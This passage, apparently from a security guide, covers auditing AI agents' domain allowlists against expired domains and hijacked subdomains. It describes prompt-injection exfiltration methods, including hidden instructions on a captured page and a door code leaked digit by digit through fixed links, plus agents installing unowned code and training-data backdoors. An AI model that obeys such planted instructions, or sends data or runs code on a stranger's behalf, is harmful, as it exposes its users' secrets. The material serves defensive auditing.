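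Every hijack they found used a resource whose name the customer could choose. They found none at Google Cloud, which assigns random names, and none in which someone had exploited an A record by requesting IP addresses from the cloud provider until the right one came up. An auditor with limited time should therefore check CNAMEs to services with freely chosen names before A records.

There is some evidence of data theft. With help from a threat intelligence organisation, the team found 83 stolen login cookies for sale, linked to three subdomains that a hijacker controlled at the time. The study recognised hijacks by the pages they displayed, so it could easily have missed theft by a hijacker who only logged image requests, as Noma did, and didn't put up a gambling page.

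The group behind the CDC hijack, which Infoblox calls Hazy Hawk, also made its money from web traffic. Portal and Burton report that it has taken subdomains from dozens of major organisations, including the University of California, Berkeley, and the accounting firm Deloitte, since at least December 2023. It used resources at Amazon, Azure, Cloudflare, GitHub and other providers. Its pages promised videos and sent visitors to scams and malware, depending on their device and location.

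`js.org` gives JavaScript developers free subdomains for their projects. Hazy Hawk hijacked one of them, `share.js.org`, in November 2024, and the developer who had been using it did not hear about the problem until January. The safety of a wildcard entry for a domain like `js.org` depends on hundreds of unrelated people looking after their own projects.

### AI agents as attackers' tools and as targets

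Portal and Burton thought in 2025 that finding claimable cloud resources took skill, good DNS data and a lot of manual work. Silent Push found that AI removes much of the manual work. Its researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a list of target organisations and information about vulnerable providers, and within hours had a script for mass takeovers. They also had Silent Push's own DNS data, which most attackers lack.

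Silent Push says that it "automated the takeover" of 4,000 subdomains but describes only four of the takeovers, so it is unclear how many subdomains it took over. It also says that 7,000 subdomains needed further checks and that 5,000 of those were safe, but the figures add up to its total of 16,000 only if the 5,000 are separate from the 7,000. The project is good evidence that the search has become faster, but these unclear counts make it a poor basis for estimating how many subdomains an attacker could take.

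In January 2026, the internet company Akamai warned in *Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) that a hijacked company subdomain could turn into an "automated data exfiltration pipeline", and Network World covered the warning in March. In the scenario, an attacker claims `analytics.mycompany.com` and puts hidden instructions on the page. An employee's AI agent reads the page, follows the instructions, collects internal information and writes a summary back into the page, where the attacker can read it.

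Bachu does not cite an incident, and Akamai sells a product that looks for dangling records. The last step also works only if the agent can type into the page or send data to it, so an assistant that only shows its summary to the employee would not leak the summary this way. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Network World that the underlying problem was an old one of "cloud hygiene" and that automation makes it more serious.

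In Akamai's scenario, the subdomain both supplies the malicious instructions and receives the data. Receiving the data matters more for an allowlist, because the instructions can arrive by another route, such as a web form or an email.

Infoblox, Silent Push, Akamai and Network World do not describe any real case in which data left an AI product through a taken-over subdomain. The academic studies don't either, though they were not designed to find one. ForcedLeak is the closest case, but there Noma bought an entire expired domain instead of claiming a subdomain. Based on how the software works, the same image request should also work with a claimed subdomain that matches a wildcard entry, which is a sound reason to check for such subdomains.

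## Judging what an outsider could do with a captured domain

Someone who buys an expired domain or claims a subdomain gains only what the product lets that domain do, so some of the vulnerable domains an audit finds matter far more than others. A captured image host can receive data in an image URL, as in ForcedLeak, while a captured package host can supply software that an agent installs.

### Four questions for each entry

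An auditor can rank the findings by asking four things about each entry:

1. Can data flow out through it?
2. Can its content reach the model?
3. Can it deliver code that runs?
4. Does any of this happen without a person's approval?

Data can leak through almost any allowlist entry, because every web request sends the server the requested address, which can itself contain data. The harm depends on what the product can read. An assistant that reads tenants' email could leak door codes, while a coding agent that works on public code may hold no secrets except the keys in its environment.

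If a tool fetches a page from a captured domain and adds its text to the model's input, the domain's new owner can put instructions to the model in that text. An image that a CSP allows normally goes only to the user's browser, so it doesn't reach the model.

Code can come from a package host or from any host listed under `script-src`, the CSP directive for scripts. Some installers compare each package with a recorded hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and reject the package if the two don't match. If the project has recorded hashes for everything it installs, the answer to the third question is no.

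Requiring approval lowers an entry's rank, but perhaps not by much, because the person reviewing the request sees a domain that the company already trusts and will probably say yes.

A captured domain is most serious if it can supply code that runs without approval, because that code can read files and send them out by itself. A domain that lets the attacker both instruct the model and receive data ranks second. A domain that can only receive data ranks lower, because the attacker has to get instructions to the model another way.

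This ranking assumes that the outsider already has the domain. The registration and DNS checks show how easily they could get it, which can decide which of two similarly severe findings to rank first. A domain that anyone can register today is more urgent than one whose owner still has three weeks to restore it.

### Four findings, ranked

Suppose the property company also uses a coding agent to maintain its website. Its auditor finds four weak entries. Three are expired domains, and the fourth is the image host, which has a subdomain that an outsider can claim.

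| Rank | Finding | Data out? | Content to the model? | Code that runs? | Without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `packages.example`, a package host on the coding agent's egress allowlist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | `tenancy-law.example`, a site that the assistant's fetch tool opens without asking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | `*.flatphotos.example`, an image host in the assistant's CSP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
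| 4 | `removals.example`, a moving company that the assistant's answers may link to | If the user clicks | No | No | No |

The package host comes first because its new owner may not need prompt injection at all. If the website's configuration still names `packages.example`, the agent will download software from it at the next installation and run it. The sandbox limits the damage, but the program can still read the source code and any keys inside, and send them to the same domain. If no project uses the host any more, an attacker first has to persuade the agent to install something from it. That makes the finding less urgent, but ranking it below the others would be unwise because a successful attacker could still run code.

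The legal site ranks second because an attacker could use its domain both to give the assistant instructions and to receive the stolen data. The domain's new owner could hide instructions in an article about deposits. When the manager asks about deposits, the assistant would read the article, look up the door code and request a page on `tenancy-law.example` with the code in the URL. If the fetch tool works only in sessions with no private data, this finding belongs below the image host.

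An attacker who claims a subdomain of the image host still has to get instructions to the assistant. That is easy here because anyone can email the company, so the gap between second and third place is small. The gap would be wider for an assistant that reads only documents written by staff.

The link comes last because no data is sent until the manager clicks it. The auditor should still report it, because a link to a moving company would not look strange in an answer about a departing tenant.

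The image host would rank first if the same entry appeared under `script-src`. Willison described an attack on ChatGPT through an allowed script host in October 2026. OpenAI's CSP allowed scripts from only a handful of domains, but one was YouTube, and an attacker could make a YouTube service return JavaScript that the attacker had chosen. The script ran inside ChatGPT, where it could fetch a user's private data and send it out in an image address. The victim only had to open a shared ChatGPT link while signed in. The new owner of a captured script host could serve the script directly, without needing a quirk like the one in YouTube's service.

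### Why read-only requests still leak data

A product may limit an agent to read-only requests (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS), as OpenAI lets Codex users do. The address of such a request can still carry the secret, as in the door-code attack, so this limit alone doesn't justify answering "no" to the first question. Longer data can be split across requests. If each address carries 2,000 characters of data, fifty requests are enough for a customer list of 100,000 characters.

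Limiting HTTP methods helps protect against the misuse of legitimate hosts. An attacker with a GitHub account cannot read GitHub's server logs, so the agent has to leave the data somewhere the attacker can look, such as a comment or an uploaded file. Those actions normally need a method that the limit blocks. The protection is incomplete, since Google Forms accepted data in an ordinary image request in the Superhuman attack. The limit helps much less on a captured domain, because the attacker owns the server and can read its logs. Even there, stealing a lot of data would take many long URLs, which are easier to spot than one upload.

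The limit also requires a proxy that decrypts traffic, because one that sees only hostnames cannot tell a GET from a POST.

Allowing only specific addresses is stricter than allowing whole domains. According to Willison (2026), the fetch tool in Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. If a hidden instruction told Claude to add the user's answers to an attacker's address and open it, the tool blocked the request. But Ayush Paul found that the tool also accepted addresses embedded in web pages.

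An attacker can extract a secret even if the assistant only opens fixed links and never composes an address. For a four-digit door code, the attacker's page would need forty links, ten for each position. A hidden instruction tells the assistant to open the link that matches each digit. If the code is 4471, the assistant opens the link for 4 in the first position, the link for 4 in the second, and so on, and the attacker reads the code from the log of requests.

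### What a captured domain can send in

Recent evidence about content passing from a domain to an agent comes from cases in which agents trusted search results or references in documents. None of these cases involved allowlists, so they show what agents may do with material from a domain that a stranger controls, but not how often strangers capture allowlisted domains.

In October 2026 the company AIR Security published an attack it calls Web Hole. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* that the company's researchers tried about 2,000 queries an agent might make, covering roughly 6,500 sites. The search results included 36 sites whose domains nobody had registered, about 0.55% of the total. An attacker could register one of these domains, put instructions on the site and wait for an agent to visit. The count leaves out abandoned sites whose domains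 a stranger had already bought, as the 2012 study of website scripts did.

One of the free domains, `pyquestions.com`, came up in a search about a Python error, and another, `thestackoverflow.com`, in a search about the web framework AngularJS. SecurityLab's *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (2026) gives these examples and notes that AIR offers no evidence of mass attacks through such domains. It adds that the damage depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that only summarises may give a false answer, while one with terminal access may run the attacker's commands.

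In the Claude example, a model summarises the page before the agent reads it. Lagonsin notes that users therefore see little of what the agent received, which would make an attack harder to reconstruct.

AIR's follow-up in November covered malicious results of every kind, not only expired domains. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team sent 4,719 coding queries to eight search services. Known malicious content appeared in 534 searches, and the rate for each service ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%. These figures count exposures to malicious content, which an agent may read and ignore.

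Agents also encounter domain names in skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task. Some of these names are placeholders that an author made up for an example, so they may never have had an owner to trust. In September 2026 the security company Manifold Security found placeholder domains redirecting visitors to scams. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the domains also appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub.

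Two days earlier, *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026), in The Hacker News, had covered Manifold's findings about one such name. Unlike `example.com`, which is reserved, `third-party.com` was open for anyone to register. Since at least June 2026 it had shown Windows users a fake security check that told them to paste a command into their computer. The trick targets people, and Manifold did not show that an agent had followed the instruction. A similar name could still enter an allowlist if someone copies a sample configuration without changing it, so an auditor should look for entries such as `your-api.com`. Names that language models invent are a separate problem, and Unit 42 found about 250,000 of those unregistered.

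`third-party.com` gave Mac users an error message and other visitors a harmless page. Manifold warned that "A file scan cannot see what a website decides to send." *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that websites can recognise AI agents by their predictable technical traits and show them a malicious page that people never see. Even a parked domain that seems to hold only advertisements can show different visitors different content. Krebs on Security (2025) describes a lookalike of an FBI site that showed one visitor an ordinary parking page and sent a mobile user to deceptive content. An auditor should therefore answer the four questions from the product's settings, and should not lower a finding's rank because the page looks harmless in the auditor's own browser.

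Evidence that agents run code from unowned references came in August 2026. Some websites publish a file called `llms.txt`, which describes their documentation for language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in such files on 120 domains. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes Ars Technica as saying that many agents install the referenced content automatically. For those agents, the answer to both the third and fourth questions is yes, which supports putting the package host first.

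Reviewing the reference in advance does not solve this. In June 2026, AIR tested a fake skill that contained a link. Security scanners passed it because they examined only the submitted package, but the owner of the linked page could change its contents afterwards. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* considers the method sound but says nobody has confirmed AIR's claim to have reached 26,000 agents.

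Attackers already write web pages to manipulate AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The Web Hole research has no case of an attacker using an expired domain to do this.

### Expired domains in training data

Researchers had shown earlier that someone could influence a model during training by buying a domain. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each team that trains a model downloads the pictures itself. These lists have the same weakness as an allowlist, because if a domain expires after someone compiles the list, its next owner decides which pictures later teams receive from it.

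Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two widely used datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. Carlini and Terzis had already planted a hidden trigger in an image model by altering the same share of its training examples.

Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash of each image so that anyone who downloads it later can detect a change. Several datasets adopted this. But the check also rejects an image that its rightful owner has only resized.

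Later work suggested that the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of danger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attacker did not need more documents for the larger models, even though they trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data.

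Expired domains are less of a problem for archives that store the text of web pages, because a new owner cannot change the stored copies and can affect only later crawls. The owner must then wait for a developer to train a model on one of those crawls, whereas an agent that browses the web may read the page the same day.

### Whether the domain or the injection is at fault

One objection to ranking domains at all is that prompt injection is the real fault and the domain is incidental. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and argues that all four exploited the same flaw. Itay Ravia similarly views ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak. PipeLeak, which needed no captured domain, is probably the best evidence for this position.

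ForcedLeak needed both an agent that obeyed instructions in the form and a browser that allowed the request. Fixing either would have stopped that attack, so a company can reasonably start with whichever it can fix more reliably.

Injection defences are hard to rely on alone. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and each has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Some captured domains would be just as dangerous even if injection were stopped. An agent that installs software from `packages.example` because the project's configuration lists it can install an attacker's code without any hidden instruction. Similarly, a proxy that adds an API key to every request for a host will send the key to whoever now owns the domain.

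If a company fixes only the expired and dangling domains in its allowlist, its agent will still follow instructions from outsiders. The agent may delete a record or give a manager a false answer, neither of which requires sending data anywhere. It may also leak data through a domain that is still allowed, such as `*.amazonaws.com` in Salesforce's image rule.

An expired domain rarely causes a leak from an AI assistant by itself, but that is a poor reason to postpone the repair. A company can delete a bad entry in minutes, while prompt injection has no such quick fix. The auditor should then ask the first question again about every remaining entry.

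## Repairing the list and keeping it current

Deleting the bad entry is the quickest repair, but it helps only the copies of the list that the company can still change. Buying back the domain or correcting its DNS records protects every product that trusts the domain, including products whose makers don't know about the problem.

### Four ways to repair an entry

| Repair | Who can do it | What it stops | What it may break or leave |
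|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the entry | Whoever controls the list | Requests to the domain from every product that gets the new list | Features that still need the domain; old copies of the list |
| Re-register the expired domain | Anyone, if the name is free | Misuse of the domain against any product that trusts it | Breaks nothing, but the buyer has to keep renewing |
| Replace a wildcard with exact hosts | Whoever controls the list | Attacks through subdomains that the new list leaves out | Hosts that nobody thought to list; no help if the whole domain has expired |
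| Delete the dangling DNS record | The domain's owner | Takeover of that subdomain, whichever products trust it | Breaks nothing if the resource is really gone |

People hesitate to remove an entry because they don't know what still uses it. If an agent runs behind a proxy, the proxy's logs can show which domains it requests. OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs Codex internally lists the proxy's allow and deny events among the records that administrators can export. If a year of logs contains no request to `jcenter.bintray.com`, the entry can probably be removed. A domain with a handful of requests needs a closer look, because those requests could be an attacker's.

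For a CSP, the server can send a second, report-only header that omits the doubtful entry. The browser then reports each request that the shorter list would have blocked, but lets it through.

The same records help with replacing a wildcard with exact hostnames, since they contain the hosts that the product uses. The change can still break a service that creates a new hostname for each customer or file. PromptArmor advises approving one company's own host under `cloudapp.azure.com` instead of all of `*.azure.com`, which blocks an attacker who rents a neighbouring name. But if the company gives up its server, another customer may be able to claim the exact name that the list still allows.

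Only the photo host can delete the CNAME at `promo.example.com`. The property company can ask it to do so and remove the wildcard from its own allowlist in the meantime. If the photo host's DNS changes take weeks to get approved, it can recreate the `promo-flats` app in its own cloud account the same day so that an outsider can't claim the name, then delete the record later.

### When installed programs still carry the old list

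A browser receives the CSP header with every page it loads, so correcting it protects users the next time they load a page. A list built into a desktop program, browser extension or command-line tool stays on users' computers until they update the software, and some never do.

If the expired domain is still free, the company should act in this order:

1. Register the domain.
2. Keep it from answering web requests.
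3. Remove the entry and release the update.
4. Renew the domain for as long as old copies remain in use.

Registering the domain comes before removing it from the allowlist because the update is public. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which domain was removed, find that it is unregistered, and buy it while most users still run the old version.

The second step matters because old copies of the product and other companies' systems may keep sending data to the domain. If the buyer ran an ordinary web server there, its log would collect other people's secrets. Without one, the buyer's name server can still count lookups, which gives a rough idea of how much software still trusts the name.

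A company that buys back an expired domain has no clear date after which it can safely stop renewing it. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a 2022 report on an analytics service that had closed in 2014. Criminals re-registered its domain and used it to send card-stealing code to more than 40 online shops that were still loading the service's script. A company should therefore expect to pay for a bought-back domain for a decade or so. The fee is small, but somebody has to remember why the company owns an unused domain, because a manager who finds it on a bill and cancels it will again expose the old copies that still trust it.

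If a stranger already holds the domain, the company should remove it from the allowlist at once and block it through any other control it has. For Codex on staff computers, OpenAI describes a list of denied domains in settings that users cannot override. The company can buy the domain back later if the price is acceptable.

### Salesforce's Trusted URLs

Customers who maintain their own lists have to make these repairs themselves. In Salesforce, an administrator uses the Trusted URLs page in Setup. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, from an older version of its documentation, says this requires the "Customize Application" and "Modify All Data" permissions. The administrator enters a name, a URL and an optional description, then chooses which pages the entry covers and what those pages may load from the URL.

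A new entry covers every supported type of page and allows images by default, so an administrator who fills in only the required fields allows the kind of request that ForcedLeak used. Salesforce's instructions for Agentforce Coworker don't include a step for turning images off. PromptArmor recommends turning them off unless the agent is meant to show images from that domain. The form requires at least one permission, but an administrator who only wants links to appear could tick only fonts, and the browser would still block an injected image.

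Administrators also have reasons to add too many domains. TechNadu warned that a domain missing from the list could disrupt an agent's work, for example by blocking its links to a feedback form. One customer later reported that Agentforce was replacing every link to the company's own help articles with an address ending in `URL_Redacted`. The customer had added all the relevant domains, and then those of the test system, but the links were still missing. Entries added to fix such a problem are likely to stay on the list even if they did not help.

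Other entries come from suppliers' setup guides. ScreenMeet's *CSP Trusted Site Policy* (2021) tells administrators to add `*.screenmeet.com`, tick every option and apply the entry to all pages. Squivr's *How to Set Up Trusted URLs in Salesforce* explains that packages from Salesforce's app store may also need outside domains. If the customer drops the supplier, someone has to remember to remove the entry. If nobody does, and the supplier then fails and its domain expires, the customer has a smaller version of the `my-salesforce-cms.com` problem, which Salesforce can't fix by repairing its own list.

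The documentation describes only a syntax check on URLs. According to Salesforce's *CspTrustedSite*, administrators could save malformed addresses until this check began in February 2025. An entry has no field for an owner, an expiry date or a review date, but its 255-character description has room for a note such as "Photo host for listings. Owner: web team. Review by 1 June 2027."

CData, which sells software for connecting to other companies' databases, lists further fields that Salesforce fills in automatically, including who created an entry and when. A developer can retrieve them all with one query:

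```
SELECT EndpointUrl, Description, IsActive, CreatedDate, CreatedById
FROM CspTrustedSite
```

An auditor needs `CreatedDate` to compare with the domain's registration date. The tick box for `IsActive` switches an entry off without deleting it, so an administrator can see what breaks and restore the entry in seconds.

The query misses the addresses that Salesforce adds to the CSP and regularly updates, because they aren't in the customer's list. To see them, the auditor has to read the CSP header.

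Header size also limits how many wildcards an administrator can replace with individual hosts. For one kind of customer website, Salesforce recommends keeping the header under 3 KB. At about 30 characters per host, that leaves room for roughly 100 hosts, or fewer if the same host is listed under several content types. A customer near the limit has another reason to remove old entries.

### Giving every entry an owner and an end date

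Most allowlists check who owns a domain once, when someone adds it, if they check at all. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) examined other systems that work this way. One was Maven Central, where anyone who proves control of `example.com` can publish Java packages under the name `com.example`. Another was the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links domain names to cryptocurrency wallets. The paper counted the links that were still in force after the domain's registration had ended.

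| System | When it checks control of the domain | Links that had outlived the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| ENS, links stored on the blockchain | Once | 24% |
| Website certificates, new domains only | When an authority issues a certificate, often every 90 days | About 3% |
| ENS, links stored in the DNS | At every use | None, by design |

The certificate figure comes from six months of newly registered domains, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a certificate's expiry date limits how long a bad link can last. Maven Central had no such limit, and the median bad link there was 3.5 years old. In 214 cases, someone had published new versions of a package after its domain was re-registered. The study could not establish whether these were attacks.

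Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend checking each link at every use where possible, and otherwise giving it a time limit. An allowlist can't easily support checks at every use, because the product has no record of who is supposed to hold each domain, but it can set time limits. Each entry would have an end date, perhaps a year away, and the product would drop it on that date unless the entry's owner renewed it. Dropping an unused entry would shorten the list without breaking anything. If the entry was still in use, something would stop working and somebody would complain.

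Each entry's owner should be a team or a job title, since people leave. A warning a few weeks before the end date would prevent most breakages. The owner may renew fifty entries at once without reading them, so the renewal form should ask what each entry is for and whether the same company still runs the domain.

### Retiring a domain or a cloud resource

The photo host's dangling record came from switching things off in the wrong order. A safer order starts with the trust and ends with the resource:

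1. Remove the name from every allowlist that includes it.
2. Wait until few old copies of those lists remain in use.
3. Delete the DNS record.
4. Delete the cloud resource, once DNS caches have had time to forget the record.
5. Let the domain's registration end, if at all, only after all this.

The first step is hard for a company whose domain is on other people's lists, because it doesn't know which lists include it. It can announce the closure, as JFrog did for JCenter, but has to assume that some lists will keep the name. If software vendors have copied the domain from one another for years, the only safe choice may be to keep renewing it indefinitely.

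Before a company cancels a domain, the person who pays for its registrations should have to search the product's allowlists for it. That search would take seconds, and it might have prevented ForcedLeak if Salesforce deliberately let `my-salesforce-cms.com` expire. If the domain lapsed by accident, the missing safeguard was automatic renewal.

Automatic renewal depends on a valid payment card and a registrar account that someone can still log in to. *Domijn* (2026), a study of Dutch registrars, found that people often manage domains from personal email addresses that have appeared in data leaks. Someone who breaks into such a mailbox may be able to take a domain even if it is paid for. Every registrar in the study offered multifactor authentication, so owners can at least turn that on. The contact address should belong to a team and be at a different domain from the one it protects.

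### The chance that some name on the list will lapse

A well-run domain rarely lapses, but the chance that at least one will lapse grows with the number of domains on a list. Suppose a list depends on n domains, each with the same chance p of lapsing in a given year, and the lapses are independent. The chance that none lapses is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the 71 names in OpenAI's preset and an assumed p of 0.5%, this gives 1 − 0.995^71, or about 30%. Those names depend on only 67 registrations, and using 67 as the exponent gives about 29%. The table repeats the calculation for other lists and other values of p.

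| List | Registrable domains | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's image rule in ForcedLeak | 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Codex | 67 | 6% | 29% | 74% |
| Claude Code cloud | 84 | 8% | 34% | 82% |
| GitHub's coding agent | 101 | 10% | 40% | 87% |

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for allowlists. Maven Central's links give a rough idea. If they had all existed for the 20 years that the data cover, a loss of 15% would mean about 0.8% a year. Most are younger, so the true rate must be higher. By the same reasoning, the loss rate for ENS links stored on the blockchain was nearly 4% a year or higher, though many of those links probably belonged to people trying out a novelty.

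An assumption of 0.5% is therefore low for ordinary software publishers. It may be about right for a list full of organisations like Debian and GitHub, which are unlikely to forget a renewal. A customer's own list of small suppliers could easily have a higher rate than Maven Central.

Lapses are not fully independent either, because one company may hold several of the names and stop paying for all of them at once. For the same p, this makes a year with no lapses more likely than the formula gives, but it also raises the average number of lapses in the years that have any.

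### How often to check

To be sure of catching a deleted `.com` domain while its owner can still restore it, an auditor's script has to check the domain's status at least every 30 days. The domain spends 30 days in redemption, when it can be restored, and then five in pending delete. Even with checks every 30 days, the script may not detect the deletion until the last day of redemption.

The interval between checks should also leave time to act. If the photo host needs two weeks to find the right person and pay, the longest safe interval is 30 − 14 = 16 days. Weekly checks leave at least 23 days. A company that only has to delete a header entry can also use the five days of pending delete, but it gains little by waiting that long. A script can check even GitHub's list every day, since that takes only 101 lookups.

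Daily checks are also the best way to handle cases that don't follow the usual expiry timeline, such as registrars' auctions and country-code domains with short recovery periods. Dangling records may have no waiting period before a takeover, so the order in which the records and the resources they point to are retired matters more than the interval between checks.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, has run checks like these since 2025. If the domain in a user's email address expires, whoever registers it next can set up a mail server, ask PyPI for a password reset and take over the account. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* reports that somebody took over the package `ctx` this way in 2022 and used it to spread malware.

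PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains that when a domain enters redemption, PyPI stops treating its email addresses as verified and won't send password resets to them. PyPI chose a 30-day interval between checks, for the reason given above, but also says it checks daily. Both can be true if a daily job looks up only the domains that are due for a check.

By 18 August 2025, PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses. About 1,500 of those were in the first batch in June, and the other 300 or so followed over roughly ten weeks. The first audit of an allowlist will probably also find a large backlog of lapsed domains, and later audits far fewer. PyPI didn't publish the number of domains it checks, so its figures can't be used to calculate a lapse rate.

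PyPI's response is also worth copying. It happens automatically when a domain enters its redemption period, before a stranger can register it, and is easy to reverse if the owner pays to restore the domain. An allowlist could suspend an entry in the same way.

### Refusing domains that are too new

Scheduled checks can fail, so a product could also check a domain's age each time the domain is used. So and colleagues built LiMS, a system for websites in which a small program in the visitor's browser intercepts each request and queries a server to determine whether to allow it. One of its rules blocks any domain registered too recently, including, as they point out, domains on a CSP allowlist. This rule would have blocked the domain Noma bought, at least at first.

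Archived home pages of 85 websites, covering about a year, show how often the rule would get in the way. On 45 of the sites, no newly added domain was younger than the youngest one already there. The others would have needed occasional exceptions. The US Postal Service, for instance, linked to a new site for parcel lockers 424 days after the site's domain was registered. LiMS added between 250 and 400 milliseconds to the typical first page load and almost nothing afterwards.

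An attacker can get around a fixed age limit by buying a domain and waiting. A better rule for an allowlist would be to apply the auditor's date test automatically and refuse any domain whose current registration is newer than its entry. Waiting doesn't get around this rule. If the original owner buys the name back, someone has to approve it again, which is reasonable.

### SubdoMailing and expired names in email lists

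Criminals have already exploited expired entries in another kind of allowlist. An SPF record lists the servers that may send email for a domain, and mail systems use it to recognise forgeries. The photo host's record might read:

`example.com.  TXT  "v=spf1 include:newsletters.example -all"`

The `include:` part approves every server on the list published by `newsletters.example`, a mailing service. If the service closes and its domain expires, whoever registers it next can publish a new list of their own servers. Mail from those servers will then pass the photo host's SPF check, even though the photo host's record hasn't changed.

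In February 2024 the security company Guardio (2024) reported a campaign of this kind, which it named SubdoMailing. The victims included eBay, The Economist and Marvel. According to SecurityWeek's *Domains Once Owned by Major Firms*, the campaign used about 8,800 domains and more than 13,000 subdomains to send some five million emails a day. It had been running since at least late 2022.

TechRadar's *A massive new spam campaign is using some devious tricks* reports that the group searched SPF records for `include:` entries with defunct domains. The group also looked for subdomains with a CNAME to an expired domain. Spamhaus explains that the new owner of the expired domain can publish an SPF record there that also applies to the victim's subdomain. Red Sift (2025) adds that the messages passed DMARC, a check that builds on SPF.

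SecurityWeek reports that the number of abused domains was growing by hundreds a day, while Kaspersky's *How spammers exploit hijacked corporate domains* gives several dozen on a typical day and a record of 72. Kaspersky's figure fits the total of 8,800 domains better, since hundreds a day from late 2022 would have produced far more.

None of these accounts includes separate counts of victims with an expired name in an SPF record and victims with a dangling CNAME, so the campaign can't be used to estimate how often domains in allowlists lapse. It does show that people search public lists for expired names in bulk and buy what they find. CSP headers and vendors' published presets are just as easy to search, but an egress allowlist on an administrator's settings page is harder.

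### polyfill.io, a sale without a lapse

An expiry check will not detect a domain that changes owners while its registration is still valid. PyPI accepts this gap because it assumes that both parties to such a transfer are acting legitimately. In 2024, a transfer of this kind went badly for website owners.

`polyfill.io` supplied JavaScript that let old browsers use modern features. Willison's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reports that the Financial Times developed the service, which later became a separate project. In February 2024 a Chinese content delivery company, Funnull, took over the domain and the project's GitHub account, according to SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Hits Over 100k Websites*. Four months later, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was sending malware to phone users. More than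 100,000 websites loaded scripts from it.

A status check would have passed `polyfill.io` because the domain never went through redemption. The rule about new registrations would also have passed it, because an ordinary sale doesn't change a domain's creation date.

Looking at the scripts would have been unreliable too. The service had always sent different code to different browsers, so a site could not check the code against a single recorded hash. The malicious code ignored desktop computers and anyone who seemed to be an administrator, and it waited if it found a web analytics tool. In the sample that Sansec published, most phone users who opened a site directly had a 10 to 20% chance of being redirected, depending on the hour, so a tester who tried once on a phone would probably have seen nothing.

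SC Media's *Over 100K sites hit by Polyfill.io supply chain attack* notes that after the sale `polyfill.io` became an alias for a name under `bsclink.cn`, so anyone who had saved the old DNS records could have spotted the change. The sale had also caused public concern in February, which gave site owners who followed the news about four months to act.

After Sansec's report, Cloudflare began rewriting requests for the script to its own safe copy, and the registrar Namecheap put the domain on hold. Sansec still told site owners to remove every reference, since the hold ended the danger only "for now". Buying back a domain but leaving it on the allowlist likewise ends the danger only temporarily.

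### Signs of a new owner

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call it impractical to detect a new owner from registration records, because most records hide the registrant's name. Detection therefore has to rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | After a lapse | After a quiet sale | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New creation date | Yes | No | The old owner bought the name back |
| New registrar | Often | Sometimes | A cheaper registrar |
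| New name servers or CNAME target | Usually | Often | A new DNS or hosting supplier |
| Parking page or expired certificate | Sometimes | Sometimes | Neglect by the same owner |

Two research systems use such signs. *DomainHarvester* (2024), which builds lists of trustworthy but little-visited domains, rejects a domain if its name servers have changed since the previous crawl, or if it has a parking page or any record of an expired certificate. It can be this strict because leaving out a good domain does its list little harm. A company can't apply the same name-server rule to a coding agent's list, because it would remove `github.com` every time GitHub changed its DNS supplier.

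*DomainDynamics* (2024) instead builds a history for each domain that includes changes of registrar, status, SOA record and certificate. This suits an allowlist better, because several changes in the same week are more suspicious than one alone. The script that checks expiry can also save these details. A single change would prompt a question to the entry's owner. If the registrar, name servers and certificate authority all changed within days, the product could suspend the entry until somebody had spoken to the company behind it.

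Even that fails if someone buys the whole company and leaves its domain and servers unchanged. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention a WordPress case in which an attacker bought a plugin company with more than 20,000 active installations and released new versions containing a backdoor. To learn of such a sale in time, a customer needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice. Users of a free service like `polyfill.io` have no such contract, so they depend on someone noticing the sale in the news.
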